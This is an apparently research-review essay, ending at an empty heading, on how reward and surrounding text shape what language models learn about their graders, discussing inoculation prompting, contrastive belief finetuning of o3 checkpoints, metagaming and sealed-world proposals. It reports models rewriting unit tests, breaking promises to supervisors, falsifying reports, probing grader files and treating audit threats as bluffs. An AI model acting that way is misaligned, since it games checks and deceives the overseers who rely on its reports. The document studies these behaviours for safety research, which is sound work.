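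### The same reward with a different prompt

If a reward fits several lessons, a designer might influence which one the model learns by changing the text around it. Inoculation prompting is an attempt to do this by asking for or permitting cheating in the training prompt. The grader stays the same and still rewards cheating it can't detect. The designer removes that text at deployment, hoping the model will then stop cheating.

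The update rule shows why this could work. When the algorithm gives an attempt *y* a weight *w*, it moves the model's numbers in the direction of

*w* × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y* after the prompt *x*. The prompt is part of the formula. If *x* includes permission to cheat, the update makes cheating likelier after a prompt that permits it. The effect on prompts without the permission depends on how the model generalises from one to the other.

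The permission may also leave the model less to learn. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of attempts after the ordinary prompt and in 95% after the prompt that allows it. Training with the ordinary prompt has to make a rare behaviour common, which may take a large change to the model. With the permission, cheating is already common, so in most groups of attempts nearly every attempt passes. When all of them pass, every attempt's weight is zero and the group doesn't change the model.

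How much a reward reveals also depends on the prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, a pass for a rewritten test unexpectedly reveals a flaw in the checker, and may suggest that the designer tolerates broken rules. If the model has already read in the prompt that this environment accepts cheating, the pass reveals little new about the checker or the designer.

The evidence for the technique is promising but incomplete. The experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* involved no reward, and the technique gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

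The permission may have to be in the prompt itself. *Shallow Beliefs* tested synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents that state a belief, to try to make the model hold it. The documents described reward hacking as acceptable, but according to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, this did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model had learned to hack. A statement the model had read earlier apparently did not change the effect of a reward the way a statement beside the rewarded attempt might.

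More worryingly, the permission may hide the bad behaviour instead of preventing it. A model that has learned to cheat when a prompt allows it may cheat again whenever a later prompt sounds similar. Khursheed and colleagues showed how closely reinforcement learning can tie behaviour to wording. They rewarded answers to harmful requests written in mathematical form and penalised answers to the same requests in plain form. After training, the original model answered most new requests in mathematical form but gave hardly any harmful answers to plain requests or to requests set in a story, so a designer who tested only plain requests would have judged it safe.

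In that experiment the reward depended on the wording, unlike in inoculation prompting, so the comparison is only suggestive. Harmful answers also rose somewhat for requests rewritten as program code, a form the researchers had not rewarded, so the boundary was imperfect. A designer who relies on a sentence of permission depends on the model drawing the boundary where the designer would.

The text around a reward does not always make a difference. Khursheed and colleagues compared three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules bound the model because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. After being rewarded for misbehaviour, the three kinds of model were about equally harmful and gave similar excuses, so explaining the rules had not helped to preserve them.

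So the number of bits in a reward is a poor guide to its influence, and the accompanying text can change what a model learns from those bits. In the inoculation case, two training runs could use the same grader, tasks and number of verdicts, and differ only in one sentence of the prompt. The maximum reward information would be the same for both, yet only one of the models might go on to cheat in ordinary use.

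## Whether a model can learn what is rewarded without receiving the reward

If a sentence in the prompt can change what a model learns from a verdict, text might also be able to replace the verdict. The third position assumes that it cannot, since it holds that only the reward picks out the favoured goal. If a model could read about a grader's preferences and then behave as though it had been rewarded for following them, a designer who restricted only the reward would have left the more important source of information unrestricted.

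Testing this requires changing what a model believes about its grader without rewarding the model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a method for doing so, called contrastive synthetic document finetuning, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

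The researchers wanted to measure reward-seeking but faced the same difficulty as in CoinRun. A model that serves the designer and a model that serves the grader behave differently only when they believe the two want different things.

A prompt can state such a belief directly, but a capable model may not believe it or may suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, saw that the grader wanted one coding style and the user another. It decided that this was a test and wrote the code in the user's style. Its answer reveals little about what it would do if it believed the grader's preference was real.

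Højmark and colleagues therefore train the belief into the model. Suppose they want it to believe that OpenAI's coding grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to ordinary loops. They first write several paragraphs about an invented world in which the grader has this preference. A language model extracts the separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos, academic papers and question-and-answer threads, totaling about 10 million tokens. The researchers then train the model to predict the documents token by token, as in pretraining, without giving it any reward. The documents describe the grader's preference but never show an AI acting on it, because the model might then simply imitate that AI.

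Early trials with a single belief failed because the same behavior could come from different motives. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European Union law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too.

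The solution is to set the grader against someone else and train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want *f*),

where *f* is a feature such as comprehensions and R is the share of answers that have it. If the first copy writes comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that cared only about users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap of zero. The researchers repeat this with OpenAI's leadership and the invented law in place of users, and with two other choices of coding style. When they average over many tasks they convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate that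 is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please users, the grader and the leadership respectively. On a set of short Python tasks, the largest gaps correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned that way too, and training had moved it towards users on all four sets, so the method seems better at detecting a change in a model than at measuring which party it favours.

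Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents and the training many times before the results became reliable. A gap of zero in an unfamiliar model could therefore mean that the model doesn't seek reward, or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers then studied o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They used four checkpoints, which are copies OpenAI saved at successive points while using reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. From each checkpoint they trained 36 models, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the other party was users, the leadership or the invented law. Gaps in pairs without the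 grader changed much less. But on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

A model's choice of loops and quotation marks matters little, so the researchers also tested honesty. They wrote two sets of documents about situations where a constraint blocks a task. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

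In the test, the model must write a program, which requires a file-editing tool. The model needs administrator rights to use the tool, and it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool in order to get them. It can then keep its promise and leave the work unfinished, or break the promise and finish. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
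|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were higher in the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, where the model can avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports.

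The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of these documents as it did in the 87% result, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. The difference between its two copies came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, perhaps because both discuss honesty and promises at length. The comparison between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

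In one transcript, which the researchers picked by hand, a copy of the model combined a belief about the grader with clues in the task. It recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but noticed that unit tests would decide the result and would fail if it admitted defeat. It concluded that this could not be the kind of test in which honesty counts, so it made its promise and broke it.

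The researchers had invented both sets of documents, so the documents carried zero bits about OpenAI's true criterion for scoring code. They still moved the late checkpoint's behaviour by 78 points. Even if a designer removed every true statement about the grader from a model's pretraining text, false statements could still change the model's behaviour.

### Where the content came from and what the rewards added

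A rough formula helps to separate two things that the experiment varies:

gap ≈ *s* × *d*.

Here *d* is how much the two copies' beliefs about the grader differ, and *s* is how strongly the model acts on such a belief. When Højmark and colleagues asked each checkpoint directly what the grader preferred, every checkpoint answered correctly almost every time, so *d* was probably similar throughout. If so, the growth from 16 to 78 points came from an increase in *s*.

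On this reading, the model learned from the documents alone which of two visible goals the grader favoured, which is a problem for the third position as it stands. But this reading also suggests that reward had an effect that text did not have here. Earlier reinforcement learning had made the model more inclined to do what it thinks a grader wants, and this inclination carried over to preferences that no grader had ever rewarded.

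Models that had learned to cheat show the same pattern. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in which unit tests decided the reward, and the model had learned to rewrite the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave the original and cheating models the same documents about comprehensions and loops. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. The documents did not mention tampering with tests, so rewards for one kind of cheating had made the model more responsive to an unrelated fact about the grader's preferred Python style. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model that Redwood had trained in the same way, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to seek reward more slowly.

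*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), separates content from readiness even more clearly, because the researchers chose which facts the rewards would confirm. They invented 52 mistakes supposedly made by reward models, which are graders that imitate human ratings. These included giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong, and to Python code with variable names in an unconventional style, and giving lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about all 52 mistakes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, with example answers followed by reinforcement learning, and held back the other five.

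After reading the documents, the model could list all 52 mistakes when asked, but it exploited them about as rarely as the original model did. Training on 47 of them made it exploit those more often. It also began to exploit the remaining five, even though the researchers had removed every example answer in which one of the five could have applied and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalised them. When the researchers skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, the model exploited such mistakes much less.

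These results fit together if the documents supplied the facts and the later training supplied the habit of using them. The rewards may also have conveyed something about the five. A model that is repeatedly rewarded for acting on a document's claims has reason to trust the claims it has not tested. Suppose it starts with even odds that the list is genuine, and expects acting on a made-up claim to be rewarded one time in ten. Three successes then raise the odds to 1,000 to one. The rewards would have provided at most one bit, whether the list is reliable, and the text would have provided the rest.

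Another test by Marks and colleagues makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. They put several news articles in a prompt, one of which reported a newly discovered mistake in reward models, such as a fondness for answers formatted as program code. They then asked about a different article, such as one on solar panels. They compared the model's answers with those it gave when the article described the tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians, to check that it had not merely become suggestible. The original model and the model that had only read the documents showed almost no special interest in what reward models like. This interest grew as the model was trained on the 47 mistakes. The model was reading the article for the first time, so the rewards could not have shown it that the article was accurate.

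Each copy in the o3 experiments read about 20 million tokens meant to convey a single bit, which of two things the grader preferred. At Ord's 3 bits per token, that is about 60 million bits, eleven times the ceiling on all the rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. Højmark and colleagues used so much text because they wanted the model to hold a false and sometimes implausible belief without suspecting a test. But one article in a prompt can be enough to influence a model that has already learned to care about graders and has no reason for doubt.

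Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have a bad objective and to hide it. Their result shows that rewarding some behaviours can lead a model to adopt others it has only read about, but it does not show how often this happens unintentionally.

### What models guess when nobody tells them

In ordinary training, a model has to guess how it is graded from its pretraining text, the task and its own experience, because no researcher writes 4,600 documents about the grader. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, which tracked these guesses through o3's reinforcement learning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone grades or monitors the model, when the grading or monitoring lies outside the scenario the model has been given.

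They looked for such reasoning in the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before answering. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no alignment tasks. On ability tests, the share stayed at zero. The broader category of any reasoning about graders or oversight rose on both kinds of test. In one environment, metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise.

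The model was rewarded for solving problems and hardly ever succeeded in cheating during this part of training, so its growing attention to graders seems not to have needed rewards for cheating. If that is right, a designer could not prevent this attention just by closing every loophole in the checkers.

The model thought more about the grader as training went on, but it did not settle on one view of what the grader would reward. In one test, the model fills in a private survey that will decide which upgrades it gets. It then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. Over training, the model considered a wider range of possible criteria, but it misbehaved in about the same share of attempts at the end as at the start. This supports the third position. Pretraining and the prompt suggested many possible criteria, but without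 feedback from that environment the model could not tell which one was right.

A model can also recognise that it is being tested without knowing who is testing it or what is being rewarded. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's example, a model correctly identifies an alignment test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the reward goes to following every instruction. The model's ideas about who had set the test were no more reliable. In the five environments they studied most closely, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", though it seemed to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, so the word may not always have been a mistaken guess.

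The task also affects what a model reasons about. In one quiz, researchers warned the model in the prompt that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased greatly during training. When the researchers changed the prompt so that scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment, this reasoning did not increase in the same way.

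Models also search for the criterion. Højmark and colleagues report that in some sets of tests, checkpoints of o3 looked for the grader's files or ran commands aimed at them in up to a third of attempts. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. In August 2026 METR reported that agents in a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. Højmark and colleagues also asked Redwood's cheating version of gpt-oss-120b a simple question about coding preferences 96 times. In 23 cases it gave no usable answer because it tried to consult a project folder, a website or some other source that did not exist.

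A model that can read the grader's files can learn what is rewarded without the verdict or the documents. Written reasoning also probably understates how much models think about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of those episodes, neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

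### When a hint contradicts the instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the simplest test, in which the model does not have to guess what is rewarded. The prompt contains an instruction and a hint that the opposite behaviour will earn reward. The researchers counted how often the model gave an odd number when the hint favoured odd numbers. The late checkpoint of o3 followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the version OpenAI released did.

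*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account of their July work, describes a similar case. A checkpoint from late in training received a request for a random odd number alongside a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should ignore the request, and answered 4.

The toy environment let the researchers change one detail at a time. The model increasingly followed the hint when the label was "score" or "grade" instead of "reward", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", which suggests that the model was responding to the label's meaning and not merely to a conspicuous clue. When the researchers wrote the hint in a notoriously hard-to-follow programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then obeyed it.

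The late checkpoint still sometimes exploited the hint when the researchers added increasingly emphatic statements that they did not want it to and that doing so would be misaligned. The stated chance of an audit affected its behavior somewhat, but it would still follow the hint even when an audit was almost certain. In another version, the prompt warned that a person would read the model's reasoning whenever it disobeyed the user. In some of these attempts, the model concluded that the threat was a bluff because nobody could review so much data.

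The hint and the instruction were both text, and the model had no verdict on either. As training went on, the model followed the hint over the explicit instruction more and more often, even though the hint only mentioned reward and anyone could have typed it. This is further evidence that reinforcement learning increases readiness, and it also bears on whether reward is more credible than an instruction.

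Commenters disagreed about what the result reveals of the model's aims. One argued that only a model that cares about little besides the reward in the current episode would cheat so openly, since a model hiding a long-term plan would avoid such an obvious trap to avoid exposure. Another replied that the model's reasoning was too convoluted to support any such conclusion. The model often persuaded itself that the developers secretly wanted the exploit or would not catch it, and a model with a hidden aim might judge that such a small offence would never lead to serious retraining.

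This disagreement matters less than it might seem to a designer who wants to restrict information, because both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards while someone is grading them. They would differ once the grading stopped, but none of these tests can show this difference.

### Other ways to read the July results

The formula gap ≈ *s* × *d* assumed that the two copies' beliefs differed by the same amount at every checkpoint. That may be wrong, because a model can answer a direct question about a fact without recalling it while writing code. The late checkpoint did mention the documents' content more often, in about 11% of its longest stretches of reasoning on ten of the sets of tasks, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint.

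Højmark and colleagues tried to remove this difference by counting only the attempts in which the model correctly recalled what the documents had told it. The gap in the grader's favour still grew against each of the other three parties, with a probability of at least 99.7% in each case. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on any of those ten sets, and none on several. The control is therefore reassuring but rests on few cases, and part of the apparent growth in readiness to please graders may be a growing tendency to think of them. Either would give a designer reason to worry, since both come from training on rewards.

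Alternatively, graders may simply be closer to coding than users or company leaders are, so a model that becomes a better programmer thinks of graders more. Højmark and colleagues suggest a good test but have not yet run it. They would compare the grader with PEP 8, the official Python style guide, which is even closer to coding. For now, they point to the ten sets of tasks in which the model writes a little code in the middle of a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a safety monitor. The gap grew on most of these too, though they are still coding tasks.

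The documents may also have been more believable for some parties than for others. An automated grader could plausibly check coding style, but OpenAI's chief executive is much less likely to have a firm policy on quotation marks. This difference could make the grader look more influential than it is. It would not explain why the gap grew during training, unless the late checkpoint had also become more sceptical about everyone except the grader. When the researchers asked both checkpoints to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for every party, including the grader, by 0.2 to 0.9 of a point. But a model's rating of a document may not match how much training on it would change the model's beliefs.

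Some readers of the July paper have proposed that the readiness arises because pretraining gives a model the concepts of tests, examiners and success criteria, and reinforcement learning strengthens those concepts whenever they help it earn reward. This fits the o3 results, in which the model increasingly recognised alignment tests although this training included no alignment tasks. It would also give the second position a larger role, since the rewards would only strengthen ideas that came from text. Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour, not the model's internal workings, so their results can't confirm this explanation. One direct test would be to remove the discussion of graders from the pretraining text and see whether the same rewards still make the model attend to them.

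The same readers point out that the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, which might have taught them to put the developer's wishes first. The released o3 followed reward hints less often than the late checkpoint, which gives this some support. But safety training does not seem to remove the tendency entirely. The gpt-oss-120b model, as OpenAI released it, already leaned towards the grader by 33 points before Redwood trained it to cheat.

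The evidence about o3 is mixed. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, metagaming on an impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of attempts. On the test with falsified reports, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI leaves open whether the model came to behave honestly for its own reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Tests with contrastive documents could help distinguish these explanations, because they measure the model's behaviour rather than what it writes about its motives. If the released model's honesty also collapsed when it learned that the grader rewards something else, its good behaviour would still depend on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues' measurements of o3 stop before safety training, so they can't answer this.

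## Whether a system can be built in which reward is the main leak

Every language model in these experiments was pretrained on a large part of the internet before it received any reward, so the reward could reveal little more about the designer. Scarce reward information might still protect a designer who could close the four other channels, which are the pretraining text, the content of each task, the order of the tasks, and the changes the designer makes between training runs.

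Scarce reward information can protect anything only if the leaks through text and tasks are closed and the reward depends on something about people that the system does not already know. These requirements conflict because the easiest way to keep people out of the text and the tasks is to choose a job that has little to do with people, and the reward for such a job usually has little to do with them either.

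### A game-player that starts from the rules

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random weights and reading no text. Its tasks were board positions, and because it was its own opponent, the positions it saw and their order depended largely on its own progress. The reward was the result of the game.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the researcher Michael Cohen suggests that "optimal control" might be a better name than "reinforcement learning" for this kind of training. The program has the rules from the start and so knows what each move does, whereas an agent in the real world has to learn what its actions do.

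The results of ten million chess games, each won, drawn or lost, could carry up to 10 million × log₂ 3 bits, or about 16 million. That is three times the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But anyone with the rules and the moves can work out the result, so I(C; R | P, T, A) is zero however long training lasts. This would change if DeepMind had added a bonus for captured pieces, say nine points for a queen and one for a pawn, because the scores would then have carried human opinions about chess. A designer could hide those opinions by rewarding only the result.

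People did write the rules, so the rules contain slight evidence about those people. In Go, Black moves first and White receives several points in compensation, a number players settled on after long experience with the first player's advantage. AlphaZero has read nothing that would help it interpret that number, and it outputs only moves and a forecast of the result.

As a result, AlphaZero can only play games. Cohen notes that a programmer can provide the code for a chessboard, but not for the real world or for the most economically useful tasks Cohen can think of.

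### A prover and its theorems

A prover writes proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a checking program accepts or rejects them. Developers often build provers from language models trained on ordinary text, and these provers have the same leaks as any other language model. A designer could instead start from random weights and train the prover only on formal mathematics.

The notation contains clues about the designer, since Lean's keywords are English words and its libraries name many results after mathematicians. The designer could replace every name with a number, but the statements would still reveal some information. Competition problems often include the year of the contest, so many mentions of 2023 and 2024 would date the collection to within a few years. Even without the dates, the choice of theorems reflects human interests, because almost all true statements are too dull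 for anyone to write down. If mathematics had 32 equally likely branches and the whole list came from one of them, the list would carry five bits of information about the designer's interests.

A prover with no other knowledge could infer little about the designer from those bits. A reader who knows that banks use finite fields for encryption might guess from a list full of finite fields that the designer works in security. A prover that has never read about banks could conclude only that finite fields are common.

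Designers usually put easy problems before hard ones, so the order reflects what people find difficult. They can avoid this by letting a program pick problems that the prover currently solves about half the time.

The verdict on a proof follows from the rules of logic, but people write the program that runs the checker, and that program can have mistakes. For example, Lean accepts a file with only a warning when the writer puts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a training program that looks only for errors would pass the unfinished proof. If the prover has never seen the training program, only the verdict can reveal this mistake, so the reward is the main leak here.

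Giving less information in the reward would not close the leak, because the verdict is already only pass or fail, and a single pass is enough to make the trick more likely. The designer would do better to run a second, independent check that rejects unfinished proofs. But a stricter checker cannot help with badly translated theorems. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and a prover can find the contradiction in the task itself.

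### Language models that stop at an early date

A language model can do far more than a prover, but it needs a great deal of text written by people. Some researchers have tried to limit whose writing a model learns from by training it only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from between 1700 and 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models of pre-1918 Polish, also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers build these models mostly to study the past, or to test forecasting on a model that cannot have read what happened next.

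At Ord's 3 bits per token, talkie's text carries about 780 billion bits, roughly 150,000 times the reward ceiling for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In principle none of those bits concern an AI company, but many concern people. Luo and colleagues included 39 million tokens of proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and 193 million of parliamentary debate, so their model's training data contains a good deal about witnesses, judges and persuading an audience. Schools were also marking examinations long before 1913. An early cutoff therefore hides the designer's identity much better than it hides how people judge each other's work.

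A designer of coding systems would need a later training cutoff. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with a cutoff for every year from 2000 to 2024, which researchers built to test financial forecasts. A model with a 2012 cutoff could know modern programming languages but almost nothing about today's language models. It would still know about unit tests and automatic marking, which were common by then, so it could guess a good deal about how a checker works.

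Later information also leaks past the cutoffs. Levine and colleagues asked an earlier, smaller version of talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, and it named Franklin Roosevelt and described his legislation. The larger version knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such information can get in through misdated modern documents, new introductions and footnotes in old books, and modern transcription software, which sometimes inserts modern facts into the pages it reads.

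Some of these leaks reveal the organisations that assembled the data. Luo and colleagues had to remove library ownership stamps, and they mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still outputs "Digitized by Google". They also built their own tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because a ready-made one would have reflected modern vocabulary.

To test the cutoff, they measured how surprised each model was by 2,344 historical events, using

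bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × length in bytes),

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model considers the description improbable. Historical models became more surprised by events after their cutoffs, while Llama 3.1 8B, which has read about the whole period, was about equally surprised throughout. This is good evidence that the cutoffs work on average. It cannot show that a particular fact is missing, and a designer with a secret needs exactly that.

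Restricting a model to old text makes it much less capable. On a set of school science questions, the 1913 model scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller model trained on modern text, scored 77.4%. Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie on modern text, using the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. After seeing example Python programs, models trained on old text occasionally solved new exercises, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

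### What a modern judge puts back

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so developers train it further to answer questions. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on exchanges drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then generated new prompts, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the answers Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

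After reinforcement learning, the smaller version answered in listicles, the numbered-list articles common on the web. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes the model behave anachronistically.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to a language model for which the reward is a main leak. Its pretraining text contained almost nothing modern, yet it still picked up a modern habit. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, the same as a pass/fail verdict. Old manuals and cookbooks also contain numbered lists, so the judge may only have made an old habit much more common, as the third position would predict. The evidence is a single remark, with no measurement. The prompts were also new, so their wording may have contributed.

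Talkie's developers hope to eventually use their own historical models as judges. This would change whose preferences the reward conveys, but not how much information it can carry.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern taste out by restricting the words. They accepted an answer only if every word in it came from

V(p) ∪ A,

where V(p) is the set of words in an old source passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They trained one version of the model on 1,000 such answers and another on 287,860. Both performed about as well as historical models that had learned from modern ones, so the restriction seems to cost little.

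Using only old text in the answers does not close the channel completely, because modern judges still chose the answers. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, people reviewed them, and a language model decided which answers were good enough to keep. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese, was trained on books that a modern language model had sorted by date.

### Removing only the discussion of AI

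A designer might keep modern text and remove only what it says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without such a filter. A list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text, including discussion of AI systems and stories about malevolent machines. The researchers then asked each model which of two actions, one good and one bad, an AI assistant would take in each of thousands of difficult situations.

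The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. On a second set of questions, the figures were 40% and 22%. Random choice would give 50%, so neither model favored the bad action, but the text about AI in their training data clearly affected their predictions of what an AI would do.

Knowing that graders exist is different from knowing the designer or the criterion. The filter was designed to leave in basic knowledge about AI, and the filtered model was still trained on text about companies, programmers and tests. A designer who wanted to hide the existence of graders would have to remove much more, including most writing about software.

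Later training also weakened the effect of pretraining, but did not remove it, when Tice and colleagues gave their models the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Oddly, after this training, a model that had read extra stories about misbehaving AIs chose the bad action less often than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that later training may correct a habit more easily when the model has seen many examples of it.

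Their most effective method was to add invented documents about AIs behaving well to the pretraining text. When these made up about 1% of the text, the model chose the bad action only 9% of the time. Developers who want good behaviour therefore have a reason to tell a model more about AI, which conflicts with any plan to keep it ignorant.

### Sealed worlds

Another proposal is to replace human text with experience. The system would be trained in a simulated world rich enough to teach general skills, and nothing from outside would enter that world.

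In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered whether a "leakproof" system could be built. He concluded that a perfect seal is impossible or pointless, because a system is useful only if people can observe it, and whatever they observe affects them. Information would also leak inwards, because people design the simulated world and a clever inhabitant could draw inferences from its quirks. Chalmers therefore advised designers to minimize quirks and signs of design. He still thought an imperfect seal was worth having for early systems, since it would probably give people some time to study them.

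Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) gives a much more detailed plan. A simbox, or simulation sandbox, is a low-technology world, perhaps a fantasy setting with magic in place of machines. The agents living in it would lack even the words for computation and simulation. They would learn mainly because of a built-in motive to gain influence over their surroundings, and the designs would later shift this motive towards helping others. Human judges would score how the agents treated one another, but the agents would never receive the scores, so the designer's reward bandwidth would be zero.

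Cannell worries most about religion. Agents who expect a judgement after death have a reason to behave well whatever their real motives, which would spoil the test. He notes that human societies have repeatedly arrived at this belief, and he wants world-builders to write cultures without it. This also matters for the protective case, because a system could come to expect a judge, and behave accordingly, without any information about its designer.

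*Blog post review*, from November 2022, found the plan promising but doubted that the simulation could be both realistic and free of leaks. A simulated village might be enough to expose a psychopath, but showing how a system treats outsiders would take a larger society. A small world might also make the system less ambitious than it would be in ours. The simulation would need a great deal of background fiction that leaked nothing, and the review asks how much of it would need authors who think like security engineers.

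Others argued about how much extra training the plan needs. Cannell claimed that it needs only one extra run, the final one outside the sealed world. A critic replied that today's models learn quickly because they start from everything people have written, and that a sealed world would have to produce an equivalent from scratch. Cannell answered that about twenty years of an agent's experience, spread over many copies, should be enough, and cited a system that had learned Minecraft from the equivalent of ten years of play. But that system learned largely from videos of people playing, so it is a weak example of learning without human data.

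### The designer's revisions

All of these plans involve people who look at the results and then change something. Their judgement can reach the final system this way even if the reward rule never changes. If a designer picks the best of *k* versions in each of *m* rounds, the choices carry at most

*m* log₂ *k* bits.

Choosing among 1,000 versions in each of ten rounds gives about 100 bits. Changes to the tasks can carry far more. A designer who goes through 10,000 theorems and deletes those that led to ugly proofs makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, which could carry up to 10,000 bits about their mathematical taste. The checker still accepts exactly the proofs it accepted before. Moving the coin in CoinRun likewise changed what agents learned, though the reward rule stayed the same.

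A designer's judgement can shape a system this way, much as breeders shape wheat, without the system learning that the designer exists. A new system that starts from random weights is trained only on the current list of theorems, so it cannot tell which ones were removed. If the designer instead continues training from the previous run's weights, the order of tasks becomes a record of the designer's reactions. When a shortcut that used to pass now fails, or the tasks that allowed it stop appearing, a system with some idea of people could infer that someone noticed.

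Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure weak because people apply it less often than training does, but automation would change that. Cannell wants to train narrow AI helpers to predict the judges' ratings and then scale up the process. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, another simbox proposal, presents unlimited retries as a main attraction, but each retry gives designs that merely look good another chance to survive. If a million automatic ratings were used to decide which designs to keep, they could carry up to a million bits, about a fifth of the reward ceiling for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

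A designer can limit this channel by fixing the number of revisions in advance and reserving one final test that is used only to decide whether to end the project. That test reveals at most one bit. The designer also has to be willing to abandon a project that fails, which gets harder as the project gets more expensive.

### What a narrower reward would hide

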